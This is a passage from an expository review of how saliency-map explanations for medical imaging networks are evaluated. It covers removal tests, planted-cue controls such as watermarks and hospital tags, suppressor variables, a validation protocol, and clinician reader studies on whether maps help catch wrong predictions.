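| Healthy values | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Integrated Gradients produces the first map with a black reference and the second with a white one. Each map scores better than the other when the test fills the removed pixels with that map's reference colour. Subtracting the scores for the two orders of removal doesn't help here, because which map scores better still depends on the fill colour.

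Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the weight times the pixel value. Integrated Gradients with a black reference, occlusion and RISE rank pixels by this same product, so they do as well as any method can on a test that zeroes pixels. If the test adds random noise instead, the average change depends only on the weight, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. For example, zeroing a pixel of 0.1 with weight 3 changes the score by 0.3, and zeroing a pixel of 0.9 with weight 1 changes it by 0.9. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, which reverses the order of the two pixels. On a real network that classifies photographs, the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods also changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

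There are good replies to the charge of circularity. Methods that remove parts of the image, as the deletion test does, do not always score well on it. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, RISE had the best deletion score (0.108), but the sliding window, another such method, had the worst (0.142), behind Grad-CAM (0.123). Grad-CAM removes nothing and still shared first place on the breast MRI scans.

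Some circularity is also unavoidable, because a classifier uses a pixel if changing that pixel would change its output, so any test of faithfulness has to change pixels. Doctors usually want to know how the score would change if the tissue were healthy, which neither a black nor a white fill shows. A study can choose a fill that resembles healthy tissue, and can test each map with fills other than the one that produced it.

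A better fill would also help. Picard and colleagues want one that removes information without making the image too strange, and none of the existing fills they tested did both. With most of these fills, the network still confidently named a class when the image contained only fill. They propose filling with an image generated to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which improved the trade-off between the two goals.

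*AttributionLab* (2023) tested removal measures on networks for which the researchers knew the correct attributions. The measures agreed much less with the correct ranking of methods when the networks responded unpredictably to unfamiliar images. This suggests that much of the error in removal scores comes from the network's response to unfamiliar images, and that the scores are more trustworthy for a network that has learned to handle missing pixels.

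## Positive controls with a known right answer

Researchers can create a positive control by planting a cue that determines the label in the training images, such as a hospital tag on every positive scan. If accuracy tests then show that the trained network relies on the cue, a map that misses it is wrong.

Researchers test a measure by using it to score the maps of a model already known to localize disease. If those maps score poorly, the measure is probably flawed.

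In most planted-cue studies, at least some methods marked a conspicuous cue that the network used. But several also marked the cue when the network had no reason to use it, which casts doubt on many apparent successes.

### Making sure the network uses the cue

A planted cue doesn't guarantee a known answer. If only the films from a cancer center carry a timestamp, a network could learn the timestamp, the tumors or both. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in an earlier benchmark that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds. The correct map was supposed to show only the background, but a network trained on the benchmark also did well when shown the animals alone.

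Their remedy is to spoil the labels before planting the cue. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

When r = 0.5, the labels are random and only the cue predicts them. A network that ignored the cue would classify at least 60% of 200 test images correctly only about 0.3% of the time, so 95% accuracy leaves no real doubt that the network uses the cue.

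The network can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and call an image negative if it has no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image would then mark an empty strip at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count importance at the top or the bottom as correct.

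### Artifacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species. For each network, they labeled the photographs at random and added one of five artifacts to only the positive ones: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy.

For these networks, nearly all of the importance in a map should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently achieved this. SHAP did best. On average, it put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the photograph, about 1.7 times as much as a uniform map would have put there by chance.

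The methods were often better at locating a watermark than at showing where one was missing. LIME covers parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't add one to an empty corner. The maps could therefore mislead people about why a network classified an image as negative.

Zhou and colleagues also made the artifacts fainter. If the network relies equally on a faint artifact and an obvious one, a good method should find both equally well, but no method did so reliably across the artifacts. This is a serious weakness because people can find obvious artifacts without a saliency map.

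With r above 0.5, the bird also carries information, so the artifact's correct share of the importance depends on how importance is defined. The researchers used Shapley values, which here divide the gain in accuracy between the artifact and the bird. Take r = 0.8 and a network that is always right. Without any information, accuracy is 50%. The artifact raises it to 100% if added first, and from at most 80% to 100% if added after the bird, so its average contribution is at least 35 points. The bird contributes at most 15. The artifact should get at least 70% of the importance, or at least 1.5 − r in general. As r rose, the share SHAP gave the watermark fell as expected, but even SHAP showed no such trend for the other artifacts.

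### Hospital tags on hand and knee radiographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test on medical images. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, and the researchers pasted the tag "MGH" onto every radiograph of a child before puberty. They also used knee radiographs and photographs of dog breeds, and tested two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

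The test for whether a network relied on a cue was to add the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, the network counted as reliant. If fewer than 10% switched, for every cue and class, it counted as normal. This tests reliance more directly than overall accuracy does because only the cue changes.

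They then computed maps of images with the tag and compared each with an ideal map that showed only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM for the network that relied on the tag and for the normal network, whose maps should not have marked it.

| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
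| Hand, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Two mostly black maps score high on SSIM anyway, so a respectable score for a reliant network has to be compared with the score for a normal one. On the knee films, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.48 for one that didn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely when the network was normal.

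By that standard, Guided Backpropagation did surprisingly well, with differences of 0.07 to 0.20. Adebayo and colleagues describe it as the best method for a known cue but the most prone to false alarms. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on the cue.

### Finding a cue nobody mentioned

A developer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for and may have no films that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore used films without the tag and compared maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from normal networks. On the hand radiographs, the SSIM between the two sets of maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone to the tag.

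The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers don't establish it. On the paper's own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so these maps did change. Maps from two equally good networks can also differ that much after retraining, and the main results don't compare such maps. A developer with only one network couldn't make that comparison.

The researchers also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants looked at a dog breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. They saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, one of which was SmoothGrad maps.

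For the classifier that relied on a cue, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, whether or not participants had the warning. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would want a clear rejection. The only group with a median of 2 had the warning and used TCAV, which scores how much a class depends on a concept the user specifies, such as the tag. The study used dog photographs, so it doesn't show how radiologists would do with radiographs, where they know what belongs on the film.

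*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown cues. It judges detection by how much information an explanation contains about the network's reliance on a cue. By this standard, explanations often contain a good deal, but in a form that people usually can't see, so they could help a program trained to read the maps but not a doctor looking at them.

### Three artifacts on chest radiographs

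In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted cues in a Stanford radiograph dataset used to train a network to detect an enlarged heart. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted edge that hid part of the bottom of the film. Each cue appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training films and on none of the negative ones. The test films had the same proportion, so accuracy rose with it, reaching almost 100% when every positive film had the cue, and would not have alerted a developer that the network was relying on the cue.

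Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels among the top 10% of the map:

sensitivity = cue pixels in the top 10% of the map / all cue pixels.

They calculated it only for films on which adding or removing the cue reversed the prediction, which ensures that the network used the cue on every film included. Each test used at most 100 films.

SHAP did best among the five methods that explain an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines. The version tested hides whole regions of the film, and one region can cover a small tag but not a long thin line. LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that generates altered versions of the film did less well. Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity to the cue was about the same whether or not the training data had linked the cue to the disease.

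This seems to conflict with Guided Backpropagation's good results on the hand and knee films, but the difference in measures may explain it. Sharp letters can rank in the top 10% of an edge-like map for any network, while SSIM also depends on how blank the rest of the map is.

Sun and colleagues also tested Attri-Net, a network built to be interpretable. It generates a map for each disease, then predicts from the maps. It had the most balanced results, and on the example film with bright lines, it was the only method to mark them clearly. However, a hospital can't apply it to a classifier it already has.

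The measure has two problems. A random map scores 0.10 on average, because its top 10% of pixels contains 10% of the cue, but the paper gives 0 as the ideal for networks trained on films without the cue. Those networks also aren't a proper negative control. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the measure includes only films whose prediction changes with the cue. If adding a tag reverses a network's prediction, the network responds to the tag even if it never saw one in training, so a map that marks the tag is correct.

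### Artificial lesions in brain MRI

A planted cue can also imitate disease. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added artificial lesions to brain slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age. Each slice has three to five lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the network has to classify the slice by their shape.

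They defined the two classes by compactness, which compares the area A of a lesion with that of a circle of the same perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA / p².

A circle has a roundness score of 1, a square 0.79, and a strip six times as long as it is wide 0.38. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The program placed the lesions at random positions in the brain, so only their shape distinguished the classes.

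To score a map, the researchers counted the n pixels in the lesions, took the n highest-valued pixels in the map, and calculated the share that fell on a lesion. This avoids using a fixed top 10% of pixels, which would be far too large for small lesions. They scored seven methods this way, including the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black reference.

The methods performed very differently on the same network, even on slices that the network classified correctly. All the networks were VGG-16s, but some were first trained to classify photographs and others to tell men's brain slices from women's. The researchers then retrained different numbers of layers on the lesions. The initial training task and the number of retrained layers both strongly affected the maps, even after correction for how well the network classified. A method that passes a positive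 control on one network may therefore fail on another with the same design and task.

Even a faithful map may not get a perfect score. The network might recognize an irregular lesion from its border, or decide from one lesion out of five, and a faithful map would then leave most of the lesion pixels blank. The score is therefore better for comparing methods on one network than for measuring how faithful any of them is.

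### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

COVID-19 radiographs are a natural version of these experiments. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on them looked accurate on films from their training sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on films from elsewhere. The researchers also warn that success at another hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the same shortcut may work there.

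This case is a less complete positive control than a planted cue. Swapping the laterality markers showed that the network used them, so a map that did not highlight them would have been wrong. But the network also used other features, and nobody knows what share of the map the markers should have had. There was also no matching network trained on images with the same markers in which the markers did not help predict the label.

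Without such a comparison, a highlighted object is only a suspected shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the film. The paper says only that these "possibly" represent shortcuts. That caution is appropriate because gradient maps can highlight sharp edges like these whether or not the model relies on them.

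### A watermark with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility in *Feature salience*, a February 2026 preprint. They began with a well-known example in which layer-wise relevance propagation marked a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was unevenly distributed between the classes, so people took the map as evidence that the method had exposed a shortcut. But the map might have marked the watermark whether or not the classifier relied on it.

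The researchers made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the informative set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each, so it was visible but useless for telling the animals apart. The last set had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table shows the AUC.

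| Training set | Tested on informative | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermark | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced watermark | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The network in the first row uses a shortcut, since it does best when the watermark goes with dogs and much worse when it doesn't. The balanced network performs about equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark has little effect on how that network ranks cats and dogs.

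A map that exposes shortcuts should therefore mark the watermark much more strongly for the first network than for the balanced one. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the test image had a watermark, and around 1 when it didn't.

They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

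| Method | Watermark visible or not | Informative or balanced training | All three training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The watermark's visibility explained at least 45% of the variation in the saliency maps, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Visibility also explained 39% of the variation in the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on any network.

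The figures in the last column are larger because the maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarked images, so they aren't evidence that the methods work. A developer who took that importance as a sign of a shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks that couldn't have learned to use the watermark.

Some of this importance may still be faithful. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on the informative test set, so the unfamiliar watermark disturbed their scores. Clark and colleagues test whether maps mark informative features, not whether they mark features the network responds to. The balanced network is stronger evidence against the methods, because its maps marked the watermark even though its performance hardly depended on it.

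The researchers also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The networks performed equally well, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The reference image probably explains much of the Integrated Gradients result, because inverting the colours turns the default reference of zeros from black to white, which is close to the light watermark. A better reference might reduce the problem for this method, but it would not necessarily make the map sensitive to what the network had learned.

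The study's relevance to medicine is limited because it used images of cats and dogs, one type of convolutional network, default settings and absolute values, and it didn't test Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, LIME or the plain gradient. But the results from the normal networks on the hand and knee radiographs support the same conclusion for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Clark and colleagues, several of whom worked on the brain MRI benchmark, suggest that artificial lesions may also make the methods look better than they are if the lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue.

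A planted cue needs a matched negative control, in which the cue is just as visible but does not predict the label. Randomizing the network's weights is a weaker control because it destroys everything the network has learned, not only its reliance on the cue.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can be useless for predicting the disease by itself and still help the network predict it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose one pixel lies over the lung, and its brightness is the sum of the disease (0 or 1) and the exposure of the film (0 or 1). Another pixel lies over the shoulder and shows only the exposure. In this example, disease and exposure are unrelated.

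| Patient | Disease | Exposure | Lung pixel | Shoulder pixel | Lung minus shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the shoulder pixel alone gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The lung pixel alone gives 75%, because a value of 1 could mean patient B or patient C. Subtracting the shoulder pixel from the lung pixel gives 100%. The gradient of this score is 1 for the lung pixel and −1 for the shoulder pixel, so a map of absolute values marks both equally.

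Researchers disagree about whether the map should mark the shoulder. Clark and colleagues argue that it shouldn't if the purpose is to find shortcuts or signs of disease, because the shoulder is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. A developer who saw it in the map might hide the shoulder to correct the network, which would lower its accuracy to 75%, and a biologist might mistakenly look for a disease of the shoulder.

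However, the network does use the shoulder pixel. If that pixel turns black on patient B's film, the score rises from 0 to 1 and a healthy person gets a positive result. A map that left the shoulder blank would be unfaithful because it would hide this dependence. Removal tests rate a map higher for marking the shoulder, which Clark and colleagues consider a fault of those tests.

Zhou and colleagues also hold that a method for explaining performance should leave uninformative features blank. They argue that any reliance on such a feature harms performance, so a good network will learn not to use it. This is reasonable for their example, a white border added to randomly chosen images, but the shoulder pixel is a counterexample because the best possible network must use it even though it is unrelated to the label.

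Most of the dispute goes away once the user says what the map is for. Someone who wants to know what could change the output needs to see the shoulder, while someone looking for signs of disease needs to know that the shoulder isn't one. Users can't tell from the map whether a region is associated with disease, but they can check the data. In the table, average shoulder brightness is 0.5 for both healthy and ill patients, while average lung brightness is 0.5 for the healthy and 1.5 for the ill. Clark and colleagues point to earlier work that combines a trained model with simple single-feature tests like this one. Such tests can miss a feature that is informative only in combination with another, so a lack of association doesn't prove that a region is harmless.

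### Using classifiers to test the measure

Low localization scores are hard to interpret if no model could have scored well on the same images. Sadanandan and Behzadan address this in their July 2026 preprint by adding two classifiers trained on chest radiographs, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. They mainly study vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer. These include three versions of the medical model MedGemma.

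The first of three tests checks whether the saliency map covers a radiologist's box better than it covers boxes moved elsewhere, using 637 cases from a Spanish dataset. The second compares the map with radiologists' outlines on 643 cases from Stanford. The third hides each of 256 image patches in turn and correlates the resulting change in the classifier's output with the map.

The vision-language models did poorly. In the box test, the basic MedGemma model put 3.7% of its attention inside the true box, compared with 4.2% to 5.2% for the control boxes. In the patch test, its attention correlated at −0.098 with the effect of covering a patch. Only LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation (0.137), but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so there was almost no image effect for its map to explain.

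According to the paper's overview diagram and conclusion, the classifiers pass all three tests. However, the paper reports classifier results for only one of them, the Stanford outlines, where the classifiers' maps beat shuffled ones on every measure. It also reports an insertion test for the DenseNet. It gives no classifier results for the box test or patch occlusion, and one passage claims only that the DenseNet passed "the annotation and insertion probes". The classifiers therefore serve as a positive control for one of the three tests, and the two tests with the most striking failures have no positive control.

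Even on the outlines, the contrast between the classifier and the vision-language models is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper stresses that no vision-language map put more than 22% of its total inside the outline, but it reports 20.9% for a classifier. The same classifier's peak fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 points more than shuffled maps. For one version of MedGemma, a map that multiplies attention by gradients reached 39.7%, 17.1 points more than shuffled maps. On insertion, the DenseNet beat a random order by 0.024. The paper calls this a real effect, but it describes effects of up to 0.024 in the vision-language models as small.

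The classifiers' maps did better than chance on the outline test, so that test can detect localization. These results don't show that a low score on the box or patch test is due to the model. The study has one partial control for occlusion, which compares covering the radiologist's box with covering a random area. For CheXagent, a vision-language model specialized in chest radiographs, this comparison showed a clear effect on the Vietnamese films. On the Spanish films, the difference was 0.038, with a margin of error that included zero. Covering a whole box can therefore detect reliance on the marked area, but this is weak evidence about a map built from 256 small patches.

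A classifier is also an imperfect control because its saliency map may be wrong. A model trained on outlines, such as the U-Net that Arun and colleagues used for pneumothorax, is a better control for a localization measure. For a measure of faithfulness, the control must be a network whose correct map is known.

### A protocol that combines the controls

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try the method on a network that is certain to use a known feature before they apply it to the real one. With the negative controls added, a hospital or developer could proceed as follows:

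1. Choose a cue like the one to be feared, such as a laterality marker or a chest tube, and plant it in the hospital's own scans. Include a faint version and a dark one, because bright objects with sharp edges are the easiest to mark.
2. Build two training sets from the same scans with their true labels. In one, put the cue on most positive scans and few negative ones. In the other, put it on half of each. A further set with random labels and the cue on every positive scan gives a stricter test, since the map should then mark only the places where the cue can appear.
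3. Train several networks of the intended design on each set. Add the cue to test scans, remove it again, and record the class score. Keep a network as a positive control only if its score changes a lot, and as a negative control only if its score hardly changes.
4. Fix the settings of the saliency method before looking at any results, including the reference image or fill, the layer, the treatment of signs and the display range.
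5. Compute maps of the same test scans, with the cue visible, for both kinds of network. Score the region where the cue can appear, and subtract the negative control's score from the positive control's. For the plain gradient on the hand radiographs, this would give 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09.
6. Score an edge detector or a classifier-free contrast map in the same way. If it marks the cue as well as the saliency method does, a high score for the positive control alone means nothing.
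7. Check the measure with an ideal map that shows only the cue, a uniform map and a map with the cue in the wrong place. If the study also measures localization of real disease, run a model trained with outlines through every test.
8. Show maps from both kinds of network to the people who will use them, without mentioning the cue, and ask which networks they would accept.
9. Apply the method to the clinical network only if it has separated the two kinds of network. When a map marks something suspicious, edit that part of the scan and see whether the score changes. If it does, check whether the region by itself predicts the label in the training data, because a region that doesn't may be a suppressor that the network needs.

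## Whether maps help to catch wrong predictions

A doctor looking at one patient's scan and its map needs to know whether that particular prediction is wrong, which the tests so far can't show. Some researchers have calculated a score for each map and checked whether it separates right predictions from wrong ones. Others have shown maps to clinicians and counted their mistakes. In both kinds of study, maps have been little help when the network is wrong. They can still make doctors more accurate overall, mainly because doctors who see them accept more of the correct predictions.

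### A map score as an error detector

Chapagai and colleagues ran the largest test of the first kind. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on a public dataset of NIH chest radiographs and applied both to 25,554 test radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They counted each pairing of a radiograph with a finding, such as pneumothorax, as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. The main analysis covers findings the networks reported as present. Between 47% and 66% of these were false positives, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

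Their map score measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest. They set three hypotheses in advance:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps for false positives are less concentrated than maps for true positives.
- Adding the map score to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

The first hypothesis held only for the DenseNet, whose maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, while in Hanoi some became more concentrated and others less.

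For the other two hypotheses, the researchers used an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true positive scores higher than a randomly chosen false positive. Confidence is how far the network's output lies above its cut-off for reporting the finding. The baseline in the last column of the table is a detector that combines confidence with a check of whether the output stays the same when the radiograph is mirrored. The researchers fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without the map score.

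| DenseNet, positive findings | Map score alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding the map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At the training hospital, the map score was no better than guessing at identifying wrong predictions, while confidence was modestly informative. The transformer's map score reached 0.522 to 0.536, and adding it to the detector improved performance by at most 0.005. The margins of error rule out an improvement above 0.011 for either network at any site.

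In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by map score slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

Among NIH findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated DenseNet maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted to the NIH data gave the map score a small negative weight. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated maps were more often right, and the same weight made the detector worse. Scores from LIME and SHAP maps moved in the same direction between the two sites, which suggests that Grad-CAM didn't cause the reversal.

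"Reversal" slightly overstates the change, since the map score at the NIH was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change came from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts are always more concentrated than maps for fibrosis, and a network reports each finding 100 times. If 80 of the heart reports and 30 of the fibrosis reports are right, the map score has an AUC of 0.75, even though it can't separate right reports from wrong ones within either finding. If the two figures are swapped at another hospital, the AUC is 0.25. In the actual data, the median AUC within single findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

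Refitting the detector with labelled local cases raised the AUC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. It produced no reliable gain for positive findings. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated DenseNet maps than correct negatives, probably because many had evidence just short of the cut-off.

This is a small result in favour of maps, but Chapagai and colleagues would rather use the labelled cases to reset the cut-offs. With the NIH cut-offs, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the films reasonably well. If a hospital displayed maps only for positive findings, doctors would see no map for nearly all of the Stanford patients with edema.

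### Why a false positive can have a convincing map

A network can give pneumonia a high score whether or not the patient has it. If it misclassifies an old scar as an infection, for example, a faithful map would mark the scar, and the doctor would see a red patch over a white area in the lung. For the DenseNet, this follows partly from the arithmetic, because the full map divides the class score among locations in the image, so a high score requires high values somewhere on the map.

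The DenseNet's maps had similar median scores for true and false positives. Fewer than 3% of the maps were less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be. A hospital that treated those maps as warnings would catch at most about 6% of the false positives, even if every warning were correct.

However, the map score is crude. The chest region contained almost all of the area that radiologists marked, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as highly as one that highlights the lesion. A radiologist might notice the wrong lung at once, and could also judge whether the highlighted tissue looks diseased. The study didn't have radiologists read the maps, so it can't show how often they would catch such errors.

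Another weakness is that software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some of the NIH "false positives" are probably real findings missing from the labels. The Stanford and Hanoi labels came from groups of radiologists, so this problem doesn't explain the poor results there.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest radiograph, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

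Each clinician was to diagnose two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
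|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out some protection. But even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the 11.3-point drop that the biased model caused.

### Where maps made readers more accurate

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to read 50 chest radiographs for lung lesions with either a network's score alone or the score and a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on films with lesions and the accuracy on films without them, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the score and map, a difference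 of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

But the maps did not help the radiologists catch the network's mistakes. In the preprint, Senoner and colleagues report that radiologists with maps accepted 82.1% of the correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without. They overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without maps. Judging from the published accuracy figures, the network was wrong on only five of the 50 films, so the difference in overruling could easily be due to chance. On average, the maps led to about four more correct readings per 50 films. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

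The same researchers got a different result in a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected pictures of circuit boards. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A missing component is probably easy to confirm once a map marks the spot, while a radiologist may remain unsure about a faint shadow in the lung even after a long look.

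*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) allows a similar comparison. In its reader study, radiologists saw a vision transformer's prediction, first without a saliency map and then with one. Adding the map raised overall sensitivity from 64% to 65% and left specificity at 84%. Subtracting the results for correct predictions from the totals gives the results for wrong ones. When the network had missed a pneumothorax, the radiologists found it in 49 of 120 readings without the map and 51 with it. When the network had predicted a pneumothorax that wasn't there, they correctly ruled it out in 70 of 90 readings both times.

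Studies with weaker designs have reported larger improvements. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the accuracy of three radiologists rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they read the same 912 images first without maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each image twice. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* evaluates boxes drawn by a network designed to be interpretable, and three of the six eye doctors who tested it were among the paper's authors.

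### What happens when the prediction is wrong

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but some of the improvement came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one study that the review cites as positive, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the surgeons made to their decisions because of the explanations were for the worse.

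Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Of the two explanations that protected clinicians, one showed similar cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and neither relied on ordinary heat maps.

Better saliency methods may not be enough to help doctors catch wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Even heat maps that the researchers had designed by hand didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. In a real emergency department, 45 physicians saw Grad-CAM maps with COVID-19 predictions and did not change their diagnoses.

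Two studies gave more encouraging results. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest radiographs and found that written explanations made them rely too much on the network. Adding saliency maps to the text reduced this effect. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* used photographs of people with genetic syndromes and found that users' confidence fell by 0.154 after a wrong prediction with a map and by 0.056 without one. The standard errors were large, so this difference needs confirmation.

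The network's confidence was a better sign of error than the map in Chapagai and colleagues' data, but doctors shown confidence instead of a map may not use it well. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high confidence scores made 28 clinicians trust a breast cancer system more, but also made them rely on it too much and lowered their accuracy.

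### Single decisions and audits

These results count mainly against using maps to check single decisions. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment spent about ten seconds on each film. In that time, a doctor can see which area a map highlights, but can't edit the scan and run the network again to find out whether that area affected the prediction.

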